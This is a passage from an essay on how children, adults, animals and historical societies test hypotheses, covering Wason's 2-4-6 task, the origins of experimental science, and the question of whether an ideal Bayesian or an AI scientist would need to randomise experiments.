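Kuhn found a different problem in older children when she had them investigate a simulated earthquake zone with five features they could vary, such as the type of bedrock and the level of radon gas. Only three features affected the risk of an earthquake. Mark, aged 11, changed all five at once. After four trials, he was wrong about three of the features, yet he rated his certainty at nine out of ten. Robbie, aged 12, changed only the bedrock, and he could explain that any difference in the result would then have to come from it. Kuhn doesn't think this is simply a matter of age. In her earlier research, some adults examined data for seven or eight weekly sessions,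 found no support for their theory, and still maintained that the data showed they were right.

Gopnik concedes that preschoolers, like ordinary adults, don't necessarily know that they are revising hypotheses. This doesn't seem to weaken her view, since people can follow a method without being able to describe it. The earthquake results limit her view more seriously, because they suggest that an ability that works well with two beads can fail with five features. This fits Cook and colleagues' prediction that more variables, or variables children already have opinions about, would easily disrupt spontaneous experiments.

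Some children may also be trying to get a good result rather than find out what causes it. Brad, aged 10, was trying to prevent an earthquake, and he chose a type of bedrock because it had "seemed to work out pretty good" the last time. Repeating whatever worked is a reasonable way to do that. Changing several things at once after a bad result is reasonable too, although it makes it hard to learn which change mattered.

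### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule once they felt sure of it. A run might go like this:

| Numbers proposed | Reason for trying them | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|
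| 8, 10, 12 | Even numbers going up by two | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Maybe odd numbers work too | Yes |
| 101, 103, 105 | Maybe large numbers work too | Yes |
| *Announces "numbers that go up by two"* | | *Wrong* |
| 10, 20, 30 | Maybe any equal steps will do | Yes |
| 5, 50, 95 | Equal steps again | Yes |
| *Announces "equal steps"* | | *Wrong* |
| 4, 5, 90 | Unequal steps | Yes |
| 9, 6, 1 | Going down | No |
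| *Announces "numbers in increasing order"* | | *Right* |

The player's first five choices all fit her current theory, so she keeps hearing "yes" and becomes more confident in a wrong theory. Proposing 4, 5, 90 at the start would have refuted both theories in one turn. Only six of Wason's students named the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Popper thought investigators should try to eliminate their own hypotheses, and Wason concluded that most of the students had not tried to do so.

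### When testing what you expect makes sense

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987 that the students were using a strategy that usually works well. They called testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes" the positive test strategy. This differs from looking for confirmation, because the answer may be "no". The player who tried 101, 103, 105 could have learned that the rule excluded large numbers.

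Positive tests work best when the thing to be explained is rare. For example, a botanist wants to know which of the 1,000 plant species in a forest cause a rash. She suspects the 50 species with red stems, and she's nearly right, since 40 of them cause a rash, along with ten species without red stems. If she tests a red-stemmed species at random, she has a 20% chance of finding a counterexample to her theory (10 out of 50). If she tests one of the other species, the chance is only about 1% (10 out of 950). The positive test is 19 times as likely to refute her theory, so if she follows Popper's advice, she should test the plants she expects to cause a rash.

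The strategy fails when a hypothesis is too narrow, so that every case it covers also fits the true rule. Using whole numbers from 1 to 20, a player in Wason's task can propose 8,000 sets of three. Only 16 of them go up by two, and all 16 fit the true rule of increasing order, so no positive test of "numbers that go up by two" can get a "no". Of the other 7,984 sets, 1,124 are also increasing, so a player who picked one of the 7,984 at random would discover her mistake about one time in seven.

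If Wason's rule had been "even numbers that go up by two" and a player had guessed "increasing numbers", positive tests would have refuted the guess almost immediately. Wason chose a very broad rule and illustrated it with an example that suggested narrow ones. It's fair to use his task to criticize people who never vary their strategy, because an investigator can't tell in advance whether her hypothesis is too broad or too narrow. But the task is unusual, and it doesn't show that people's ordinary way of testing is bad.

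A small change to the instructions also makes the task much easier. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues told students that there were two rules, one for "DAX" sets and one for "MED" sets, and that every set of numbers was one or the other. MED sets were those that broke Wason's rule. About 60% of the students got the rule right on their first announcement. They could look for examples of MED, which meant testing the cases that Wason's students had neglected. People can evidently use such cases, but often don't think to look for them.

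### Learning to change one thing at a time

In a 1999 study, Zhe Chen and David Klahr tested how well 87 children in the second to fourth grades, aged roughly seven to ten, could set up controlled experiments, such as rolling balls down two ramps that differ only in steepness. At first, children in the group that would receive the most explicit training made valid comparisons in about 34% of trials. After an adult explained why a comparison is uninformative when several things differ, the figure rose to 65%, and it stayed above 60% when the children worked with different equipment.

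Klahr and Milena Nigam compared this kind of instruction with free experimentation in 2004. Of 52 children who received instruction, 40 went on to design at least three valid comparisons out of four, compared with 12 of the 52 who experimented by themselves. So roughly a quarter of the untaught children quickly worked out the method, and instruction about tripled that share. Children may need longer to discover it. Kuhn reports that people who return to the same kind of problem over many sessions gradually use better strategies more often, though they don't abandon the poor ones all at once.

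Martin Schwichow and colleagues combined 72 studies of such training in a 2016 meta-analysis. On average, training raised scores by 0.61 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better than about 73% of untrained ones. Training had larger effects when teachers demonstrated a good experiment or confronted students with the flaws in a bad one.

That is a large effect for something people supposedly do by nature. One way to reconcile it with the bead experiments is that children already want to find out what causes what and have some ways of doing so in simple cases. Teaching gives them a rule that still works when there are too many variables to keep in mind.

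Teaching can also discourage exploration. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found that preschoolers who had seen an adult teach one function of a toy played almost exclusively with that function. Children who saw the same function without a complete lesson explored more broadly. Sticking to the taught function is sensible if the teacher knows the toy well, since she would probably have mentioned anything else it could do, but it's a bad response if she doesn't.

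### Are more intelligent people better at testing?

If intelligence led to good testing, people who score higher on intelligence tests should test better. Some evidence that they do comes from another of Wason's puzzles. It uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other" is false. The answer is the A and the 7, because only an A without a 4 would break the rule. Most people choose the A alone or the A and the 4. Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in 1998 that students who solved this puzzle had higher average scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam that correlates strongly with intelligence tests.

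In 2014, Daniela Mayer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 155 fourth-graders. Children who reasoned better about experiments and evidence tended to do better on intelligence tests, but the connection was loose enough that scientific reasoning seemed to be a separate ability.

Other errors have almost nothing to do with intelligence. In 2007, Stanovich and West asked more than 1,400 university students to judge factual claims that were unwelcome to some of them. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. More intelligent students were just as likely to favour their own side. In 2008, they reported that several other biases were also nearly unrelated to intelligence, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a person's estimate, and the sunk cost effect, in which people persist with a bad plan because they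 have already paid for it.

They explain the difference by what each task demands. The card puzzle is obviously a logic problem, so people know they need to think carefully, and those who are better at it succeed more often. A smoker gets no such cue that she is judging the evidence about smoke by a different standard. To correct a bias, a person has to notice it and know a better method, and intelligence doesn't automatically provide either. Favouring one's own side is an especially serious problem for hypothesis testing because investigators usually have a side.

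These studies compare university students with each other, and students vary less in ability than people in general. We can't infer from a near-zero correlation among students how a mind far outside the human range would behave, but it is evidence against the assumption that greater intelligence automatically brings good research habits.

### Rats and crows

Other animals can show whether parts of this ability exist without language or culture. In 2006, Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by food. A rat that treats the light as the cause of both can take the tone as a sign that food may be coming. The researchers then gave some of the rats a lever that produced the tone. These rats checked for food less often than rats that heard the tone without causing it. When the researchers used a different sound that had come directly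 before food, the rats checked equally often whether or not they had produced it.

The rats seemed not to treat a tone they had caused as evidence about the light, just as a greenhouse owner who starts the fan by hand learns nothing about the thermostat. In 2009, Dominic Dwyer and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that pressing a lever gets in the way of checking a food tray. Even if Blaisdell's interpretation is right, the rats drew a conclusion from an intervention the researchers had arranged, and didn't press the lever to find out whether the light caused the tone.

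New Caledonian crows make tools from twigs and leaves, so they seem better candidates for planning an intervention. In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues, including Gopnik, let crows and two-year-old children see that the movement of a block made a machine release a reward. The children then used the block to work the machine themselves without being shown how, but the crows did not. Ivo Jacobs and colleagues argued in 2015 that birds of the crow family can create such interventions, but Taylor's group found their evidence inconclusive.

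If the original result is right, an animal can be good at making tools without being able to turn something it has only observed into a new action, even though these abilities go together in people.

### What one species can show

Evidence from humans alone can show that a research method isn't necessary for general intelligence. Adults who fail the 2-4-6 task still learn languages, run businesses and cope with unfamiliar problems, so general intelligence doesn't require a disciplined habit of trying to refute one's own ideas. It also doesn't require an explicit rule about changing one thing at a time, which most children don't discover quickly and many adults don't follow.

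Evidence from people can't show in the same way that general intelligence requires simpler forms of testing. Billions of people test hypotheses, but they count as one case because they inherited much the same brain from the same ancestors. They also share hands that can pull beads apart and a long childhood in which adults feed them while they play. A mind without these might explore less, or in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

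Evidence from animals distantly related to us would be more informative. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived more than 300 million years ago and probably didn't experiment. If crows do invent interventions to answer questions, they almost certainly evolved the ability separately, which would support the view that a wide range of capable agents find it useful. The same finding in chimpanzees would be weaker evidence, because they could have inherited the ability from an ancestor they share with us.

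## Why did organised experimental science appear so late?

About half of the four-year-olds who faced a puzzling machine could work out how to test one bead at a time, so it is odd that adults took so long to organise a science around experiments. The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, and the human brain had probably reached its present shape by 35,000 years ago. The first lasting societies devoted to experiments, such as the Royal Society in London, date from the seventeenth century. People had general intelligence for tens of thousands of years without organised experimental science, so general intelligence isn't enough to produce it.

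The delay looks shorter if we count lives instead of years. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 94 billion people had lived by 1650, only about 9 billion of them before 8000 BC, roughly when farming began. Estimates for prehistory are little better than guesses, but they suggest that most of the people who could have founded an experimental science before 1650 lived in farming societies, many of which had cities and writing.

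### Did the scientific method originate only once?

King begins his survey of AI scientists by claiming that the scientific method originated only once, in seventeenth-century Europe. Whether he is right depends on which part of the method he means.

In Cairo in the early eleventh century, Ibn al-Haytham investigated whether beams of light mix when they cross. He placed several lamps in front of a small opening into a dark room, and each cast its own patch of light on the wall inside. When he covered one lamp, only its patch disappeared, and when he uncovered it, the patch came back. The beams had passed through the opening without mixing. Someone repairing a lamp reverses a change in the same way when she puts the old bulb back to see whether the fault returns.

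So people were running controlled experiments six centuries before King's date. Ibn al-Haytham lacked a community to continue the work. His *Book of Optics* seems to have had few readers in the Islamic world until about 1300, when Kamal al-Din al-Farisi, in Persia, drew on it to explain the rainbow. Al-Farisi used a glass sphere full of water as a large model of a raindrop and traced the light through it. Theodoric of Freiberg, a German friar, did much the same within a few years, apparently without knowing about al-Farisi. Both men knew Ibn al-Haytham's work, so they didn't invent experimental optics independently. Neither founded a lasting school.

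The biochemist Joseph Needham started a similar debate about China. In *Science and Civilisation in China*, which began to appear in 1954, he argued that until about the fifteenth century China had been better than Europe at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. He asked why modern science had nevertheless developed in Europe, and thought the reasons were mainly social. In his view, China's bureaucracy kept merchants weak, while European merchants gained power and encouraged measurement and calculation.

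Chinese scholars also knew how to run an experiment. In the eleventh century, the official Shen Kuo described placing a paper figure on one string of an instrument and plucking the others. The figure jumped only when he plucked the string tuned to resonate with the one under the figure.

In 1982 the historian Nathan Sivin objected to Needham's question, comparing it to asking why your name is not on page three of today's newspaper. A historian can hope to explain why something happened, but there are endless reasons why it didn't happen somewhere else. Sivin also argued that Chinese astronomy did have a scientific revolution in the seventeenth century, when astronomers adopted new mathematical methods from Europe, though it didn't transform Chinese society.

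Even if organised experimental science began only once, this is weak evidence that it was a fluke. Farming spread slowly enough for people in several parts of the world to invent it independently. But ships and printed books carried European science around the world within about three centuries, so other societies had little time to develop their own. We would therefore see a single origin whether science was extremely unlikely or several societies would each have invented it within another thousand years.

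King's claim is most plausible for communities that normally settle questions by experiment. It is false for controlled experiments, and hypothesis testing may be much older than they are.

### Hunters who check their guesses

In *The Origin of Science*, Liebenberg (2021) argues that scientific reasoning began with tracking, perhaps more than a hundred thousand years ago. He bases this largely on hunts with trackers in the Kalahari, in southern Africa. A tracker can follow footprints in soft sand, but on hard ground, where an animal leaves few marks, a skilled tracker works out where it was probably going and looks for tracks further along that route. If he finds none, he revises his guess. Liebenberg calls this speculative tracking, and it is a form of hypothesis testing.

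Trackers also try to explain failures. Gemsbok, a large antelope, usually stand and fight when dogs attack them, but on one hunt a gemsbok kept running. The hunters found fresh lion tracks near its path, and the next morning one of them suggested that the gemsbok had smelled the lions and thought they were chasing it. If he was right, hunting gemsbok with dogs should work less well near fresh lion tracks, which hunters could check on later hunts. Liebenberg points out that the lions may have had nothing to do with the gemsbok's behaviour.

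Some trackers apply similar standards to traditional stories. !Namka told Liebenberg a story in which people in the west kill the sun every evening and throw its shoulder blade back across the sky, where it grows into a new sun. He rejected it because he had never seen the bone or heard it swish overhead. Another tracker, !Nate, also rejected the story and invented his own theory, in which the wind pushes the sun across the sky and batteries make it shine. When Liebenberg asked why the batteries never ran out, !Nate said they belonged to God.

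!Nate was a skilled tracker, so he could test ideas. But a hunter who guesses wrong about where an antelope went soon finds no tracks, while he can be wrong about the sun all his life without noticing.

Liebenberg presents tracking as the answer to a puzzle raised by Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection. Wallace wrote in 1870 that hunter-gatherers had brains almost as good as a philosopher's but little use for them. Since he thought natural selection could not produce an ability before it was useful, he concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution. If tracking needs the same abilities as physics, as Liebenberg claims, natural selection could have produced those abilities.

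The philosopher Wolff (2015) thinks Liebenberg's claims about the mental demands of tracking are well supported, but calls the step from there to modern science "very debatable". Liebenberg observed hunters of the late twentieth century and later, and he has to assume that much earlier hunters reasoned in the same way. Tracking also relies mostly on observation. A tracker chooses where to look, but he doesn't run controlled experiments, such as comparing how gemsbok behave with and without a lion nearby.

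In *The roots of scientific reasoning*, Carruthers (2002) uses animal tracking as evidence that hunter-gatherers and scientists think in similar ways, but he rejects the idea that infants are already scientists. He argues that older children and adults everywhere have the mental abilities needed for basic scientific reasoning, and that science can begin once they also have the right external support, social setting and background beliefs. If he is right, organised experimental science appeared late more because those conditions were missing than because people lacked the intelligence for it.

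### Useful knowledge without tested theories

People also accumulated much useful knowledge without understanding why it worked. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

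Boiling alone removes manioc's bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it can leave enough cyanide to cause serious illness after years of eating the root. Suppose a woman tests whether she needs the other processing steps. She eats some manioc that she has only boiled, feels fine and concludes that the other steps are unnecessary. Her experiment has misled her because the harm takes years to appear. Henrich argues that she does better to copy the whole procedure, even if nobody can tell her what each step is for. The Portuguese brought manioc to Africa in the sixteenth century without the Amazonian methods of processing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem in parts of the continent.

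Copying doesn't explain where the procedure came from. Henrich argues that people vary what they do, sometimes by accident, and others tend to copy those who seem healthy or successful. Over many generations, good variants can spread without anyone understanding why they work.

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether this could happen. They built a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and let it roll down a one-metre track. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which gave 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the centre and on whether the wheel's centre of mass started in a position that helped it get moving.

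The researchers put 70 French university students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Everyone except the first student in a chain also saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

| | First students in the chains | Fifth students in the chains |
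|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt, in metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average score on the test of understanding, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement, although their understanding didn't improve.

Another 70 students could also pass on a written theory. The theories made little difference to the speed of the wheels, partly because few of them were good. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better than students who inherited no theory, but they understood the other factor worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of arrangements.

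Critics have focused on the test of understanding. A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak argues that technical reasoning matters more than Derex and colleagues allowed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that students could answer "no difference" for each pair, which was always wrong. This option could have lowered scores considerably, since someone who ignored it and tossed a coin would average five out of ten, better than the students did. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without this option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

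Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. They also removed the "no difference" option, but scores on the ten pairs were still unrelated to the speed of people's wheels. People's written theories did improve over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed, because the participants had practised building wheels, not comparing pictures of them.

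This doesn't fully answer Derex and colleagues, because everyone after the first person in each Gothenburg chain had also read the previous person's theory. Theories could therefore have improved partly through copying, as the wheels did.

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports another objection, from Olivier Morin, who studies cultural evolution. He points out that the students did not tinker at random, since they avoided arrangements that were bad in both respects. Derex and colleagues had noticed this too. They claim only that people can improve a technology without a matching improvement in their understanding, not that they do so without thinking.

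That more modest claim seems right, but it doesn't support the idea that people can do without experiments. Each attempt was an intervention with a measured result, and the students could see which arrangements had done better. They improved the wheel by experimenting, without a good theory. Their success also depended on quick feedback, since each run took about half a minute, while someone testing manioc would have to wait years.

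### When particular practices appeared

Several practices that now seem basic to experimental science developed separately, over many centuries. A Chinese book on medicines from 1061 describes a test for genuine ginseng in which two people run together after one of them has taken it. If the ginseng is genuine, the other person should run out of breath first. The test includes a comparison, but the two runners may not have been equally fit.

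In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind made a careful comparison of scurvy treatments aboard HMS *Salisbury*. He chose twelve sailors whose scurvy seemed as similar as possible, gave them the same basic diet, and divided them into six pairs. Five of the pairs received cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, seawater or a medicinal paste. The sixth received two oranges and a lemon each day, and one of the two men was fit for duty after six days.

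Lind had run a good experiment, but he didn't understand the result. He thought damp air was a major cause of scurvy, and he recommended preserving juice by heating it slowly, which destroyed much of its vitamin C. The Royal Navy didn't begin to issue lemon juice widely until 1795.

Lind decided for himself which sailors would get which treatment. A century earlier, the physician Jan Baptist van Helmont had proposed a stricter test. In a book published in 1648, he challenged his opponents to divide several hundred patients into two groups by casting lots. They would treat one group with bloodletting, he would treat the other without it, and they would compare the number of funerals. Nobody seems to have accepted the challenge.

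The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow were probably the first to use randomisation systematically in an experiment. In work they presented in 1884, they tested whether people can sense differences in pressure too small to notice consciously. They used shuffled cards to decide whether the pressure would increase or decrease, so that the person being tested couldn't anticipate the order. Even when the person felt no difference, he guessed right more often than chance would predict.

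Ronald Fisher made randomisation a general principle at the Rothamsted agricultural research station in the 1920s. He assigned treatments to plots of land at random so that differences in the soil would not systematically favour one of them. He also rejected the rule that an experimenter should change only one thing at a time. To study three fertilisers, he would apply all eight possible combinations, including none, to different plots. Every plot then provides information about all three fertilisers, and the experimenter can see whether one works better alongside another. Mark, the 11-year-old who changed all five features of the earthquake simulation at once, could have learned a lot that way if he had planned which combinations to try.

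Medicine adopted randomisation later. In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 107 patients with severe tuberculosis. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers in sealed envelopes to decide who would receive it. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest.

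Newton, Faraday and Darwin all worked without randomised trials. Randomisation is therefore unnecessary for some of the best science, and any mind as capable as theirs might also do without it, at least on the problems they worked on.

### Explanations of the delay

The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) that science depends on an "iron rule" that scientists may appeal only to empirical evidence in their published arguments. They can draw inspiration from religion, philosophy or the beauty of an equation, but they can't use these to win a scientific dispute. An ambitious scientist therefore has to produce new evidence, even if it takes years of tedious work. Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, for example, spent more than a decade competing to identify a hormone, and their laboratories had to process tonnes of sheep and pig brains to obtain tiny amounts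 of it.

Strevens thinks the rule appeared so late because it is unreasonable. A sensible thinker wants to consider everything relevant to a question, but the rule requires scientists to leave some of it out. He suggests that Europeans became willing to accept such a restriction after the religious wars of the seventeenth century, when they were learning to keep private faith separate from public life.

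If he's right, greater intelligence would not have produced science sooner, and might even have made the rule harder to accept. However, early scientists didn't follow it consistently. In the *Principia*, Newton published an argument for God alongside his calculations about motion and gravity. Liebenberg quotes the book's conclusion, where Newton credits the solar system to "an intelligent and powerful Being".

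The historian David Wootton gives a different explanation in *The Invention of Science* (2015). He argues that educated Europeans before Columbus generally thought of knowledge as something to recover from the ancients, and had no clear concept of discovery. The voyages to America showed that the ancients had missed entire continents. Printing then let people compare identical copies of tables and diagrams, publish corrections and argue about who had found something first. When a new star appeared in 1572, astronomers across Europe measured its position and published their results, and Tycho Brahe used such measurements to argue that the heavens could change.

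This explains why results began to accumulate, which they had not done after Ibn al-Haytham. But printing can't be enough, because China had it centuries before Europe. Shen Kuo, who experimented with the paper figure, also wrote the earliest known description of movable type. The claim about discovery is harder to assess, because people can have an idea without a word for it. Archimedes, for example, is said to have shouted "I have found it" some 1,700 years before Columbus sailed.

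A lack of instruments may also explain the delay. Europeans acquired the telescope, the barometer, the air pump and the pendulum clock between about 1608 and 1656, and each made it possible to study things that nobody could study before. Yet many important experiments needed no new equipment. Galileo studied falling bodies by rolling a ball down a sloping groove and timing it by weighing the water that ran out of a container, which Archimedes could also have done.

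Wealth has a similar weakness as an explanation. Experiments require people with free time and money, and Robert Boyle paid for his air pump out of a large inheritance. But Song dynasty China and medieval Baghdad were also rich and supported many scholars. Krauss observes in *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* that leading scientists have concentrated on broad factors such as culture, cooperation and geography. Such factors were also present in many places where organised experimental science didn't appear.

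The most plausible account combines these explanations. Cheap printed copies let results accumulate, new instruments produced unexpected observations, and people could earn a reputation by arguing from evidence. But historians have only one case, and they can't observe what would have happened without the printing press. Like the greenhouse records, the history fits several causal explanations equally well.

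### Did Galileo follow a method?

All these explanations assume there was a method to discover. Paul Feyerabend denied this in *Against Method* (1975). He argued that, for any proposed rule of method, scientists have sometimes made progress by breaking it. His main example was Galileo's defence of Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves.

One of the best arguments against the theory that the Earth rotates was that a stone dropped from a tower lands at the tower's foot. If the theory is right, the ground at Pisa moves east at about 335 metres per second, so during a two-second fall the tower should move about 670 metres and leave the stone far behind. It seems that anyone who followed Popper's advice to reject refuted theories should have rejected this one.

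Galileo kept the theory and changed the interpretation of the observation. He said the stone shares the tower's motion, just as a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast. In his *Dialogue* of 1632, the character who speaks for him says he is sure of this result without doing the experiment. Galileo also relied on a telescope whose workings he couldn't fully explain. When he demonstrated it in Bologna in 1610, several scholars failed to see Jupiter's moons clearly. Feyerabend argued that Galileo won partly through rhetoric, and that stricter rules would have stopped him. He wrote that the only principle that would never hold back progress is "anything goes", though he meant this as a joke to mock people who wanted a principle.

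The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably protect a central theory from apparent refutations as long as it kept leading to successful new predictions. Copernicus's theory met this standard when Galileo's telescope showed in 1610 that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, as the theory implied. Feyerabend replied that Lakatos had set no time limit. A scientist whose theory has failed for fifty years can always say that its successes are still to come, so the rule never forbids anything.

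Feyerabend also chose a success, Galileo, as his example. Many people have clung to theories that the evidence seemed to refute, and most of them were probably just wrong. A rule that delays one Galileo may still be a good one if it keeps a hundred other scientists from wasting their careers. To find out, we would need to count the failures too, but historians have much less reason to write about them.

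Pierre Gassendi eventually did the ship experiment in 1640. He had stones dropped from the mast of a fast-moving galley near Marseille, and they landed at the foot of the mast. Galileo's story shows that a good investigator may defend an idea before testing it and may doubt an observation that seems to refute it. It is not an example of an investigator succeeding without the evidence ever mattering. Feyerabend therefore has a strong case against a fixed sequence of steps, but a much weaker one against hypothesis testing.

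### What carries over to a machine

A machine trained on the written record doesn't have to invent experimental science, because it can read about Lind and Fisher and starts with the idea of discovery and the results of centuries of measurement. Adopting a method is usually much easier than inventing it. Liebenberg reports that Kalahari trackers, some of whom can't read, have collected data for modern research on handheld computers and become co-authors of scientific papers. The long delay before the seventeenth century is therefore little reason to expect a similar delay in machines.

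The record also contains hypotheses that nobody has noticed. King describes how Don Swanson found one in 1986 by connecting separate sets of medical papers. Some linked fish oil to changes in blood thickness, and others linked blood thickness to Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers close up. No paper had connected fish oil with the syndrome. Swanson formed the hypothesis by reading, but it took a clinical trial, published in 1989, to show that fish oil helped some patients.

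Inherited knowledge can also mislead a machine. The students who inherited half a theory of the wheel explored less and learned less about the other half, and a model that has read thousands of papers based on the same incomplete theory might do the same. It could also make the opposite mistake, like the woman who tested her manioc too soon. Many laboratory procedures include steps that nobody has justified in writing. If a machine removes every step that can be skipped without an immediate problem, it will sometimes remove one that prevents a problem years later.

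Strevens's rule may not carry over to machines so easily. If it works mainly by pushing ambitious people to do tedious measurements, a machine that will measure anything on request doesn't need it, and could also give some weight to elegance or philosophical argument. But people deciding whether to rely on the machine's conclusions can't easily check its sense of elegance, so they would still have reason to ask it for evidence.

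## Which scientific practices are remedies for human limits?

Some research practices deal with difficulties that any investigator would face, such as noisy measurements. Others may exist only because human investigators forget things, hope for particular results and can't read everything. King thinks much of the organisation of modern science is a response to human limits like these. Papers are short enough for people to read, research groups are small enough for people to coordinate, and disciplines divide up knowledge because nobody can master all of it. He expects AI scientists to be free of these limits. To judge which practices are remedies for human limits, we can ask what problem each one solves and whether another kind of mind would have it.

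### Would an ideal Bayesian randomise?

An ideal Bayesian working alone gains nothing by randomising, although many researchers regard the randomised trial as the best kind of experiment. Suppose a grower has eight tomato plants in a row leading away from a window, and she wants to test a fertiliser on four of them. By her own estimate, fertilising every second plant would give her 0.30 bits of information. Fertilising the four nearest the window would give her only 0.05 bits, because light could explain any extra growth. If she tosses a coin to choose between the designs, she can expect the average of the two, 0.175 bits.

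The same holds for any lottery over designs. Its expected value is the average of the designs' values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the value of the best design. If several designs tie for best, choosing among them at random neither helps nor hurts.

Picking the plants at random adds no evidence to the results. Under any given hypothesis, the heights the grower measured are just as probable whether a coin or her own judgment picked the four plants, as long as her judgment used only facts she has taken into account.

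The statistician Debabrata Basu made fun of relying on random selection with a story that Ghosh (2005) retells in *Role of Randomization in Bayesian Analysis*. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants. He plans to weigh Sambo, a typical one, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a random draw, but gives Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. They draw Sambo. The standard formula divides the selected animal's weight by its chance of selection, so if every elephant weighs 5 tonnes, the estimate for the herd is 5.05 tonnes. If they had drawn any other elephant, it would have been 24,500 tonnes. Averaged over many draws, the formula gives the correct total, 250 tonnes, but no single draw gives an answer close to it.

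### Experiments to learn and experiments to prove

Few Bayesians conclude that randomisation is useless. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, suspected that people need it because they are imperfect and because an investigation usually concerns more than one person. Joseph Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld developed the second reason by distinguishing between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. Ghosh quotes them as saying, "When only one decision maker is relevant we would not randomize." An experiment to prove has to convince someone else, who may suspect, for example, that the experimenter gave a new drug to the healthiest patients.

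Randomisation removes the suspicion that the experimenter steered the experiment, but Kadane and Seidenfeld point out that any rule that puts the experiment on "automatic pilot" does too. Kadane helped to design such a trial for Johns Hopkins. Each expert on a panel stated in advance which treatment they preferred for each type of patient, and chance decided only among those treatments. Every patient therefore received a treatment that at least one expert thought best for someone like them.

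Abhijit Banerjee, Sylvain Chassang, Sergio Montero and Erik Snowberg expressed the argument about audiences mathematically in 2020. According to *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design* (2019), their result is that an experimenter who only has to satisfy herself picks the treatment assignment that looks most balanced to her, while one who has to satisfy critics with different prior beliefs does better to choose at least partly at random.

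Suppose a farmer tests a fertiliser on 50 of 100 plots. She balances the two groups for drainage, which she thinks matters most. A critic thinks an old hedge has enriched half the plots, and any assignment the farmer picks by hand might happen to favour the enriched ones. If she draws the 50 plots at random, between 20 and 30 of them will be enriched about 97% of the time. The same is true of any other factor that divides the plots in half, including factors nobody has thought of.

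This protection is imperfect. If a hundred critics each name a different factor, about three should find a larger imbalance. The farmer could draw several assignments and keep the one that best balances drainage. Banerjee and colleagues found that this weakens the protection only slowly as the number of draws increases.

A lone investigator may also need to randomise if something is trying to outwit it. *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments*, a 2013 paper on how to divide subjects between treatments, proves that complete randomisation is the best defence against an adversary who chooses the outcomes to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. It also acknowledges that a Bayesian with a definite prior can always do as well with a single assignment. If nature is honest, as King says, a physicist doesn't need this defence, but someone studying people who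 want to cheat on a test does.

Limited memory is another reason to randomize. *Why Be Random?* argues that a random device helps even an agent that can work out its best action without effort, if its memory is bounded. Suppose a robot that immediately forgets each attempt faces two identical doors, one of them locked. If it follows a fixed rule, it will push the same door every time and may never get through. If it tosses a coin each time, it will get through in two attempts on average. Limited computing power has a similar effect. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 plots out of 100, so a machine might reasonably pick one at random instead of searching for the best.

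### Nine heads and three tails

The result of a significance test depends on what the experimenter planned to do, which seems strange to a Bayesian. Suppose someone tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether it favours heads. She might have planned to toss it 12 times, or to stop at the third tail. The table compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 80% of the time.

| | Planned 12 tosses | Planned to stop at the third tail |
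|---|---|---|
| Results at least as extreme | 9 or more heads in 12 tosses | 9 or more heads before the third tail |
| One-sided p-value | 299/4,096 = 0.073 | 67/2,048 = 0.033 |
| Probability of this result if the coin is fair | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| Probability of this result with the 80% coin | 0.236 | 0.059 |
| Ratio in favour of the 80% coin | 4.4 | 4.4 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, the result is significant under the second plan but not under the first, even though the coin flips came out the same. The p-values differ because they include the probability of more extreme results that didn't occur, and the plan determines what those results could have been.

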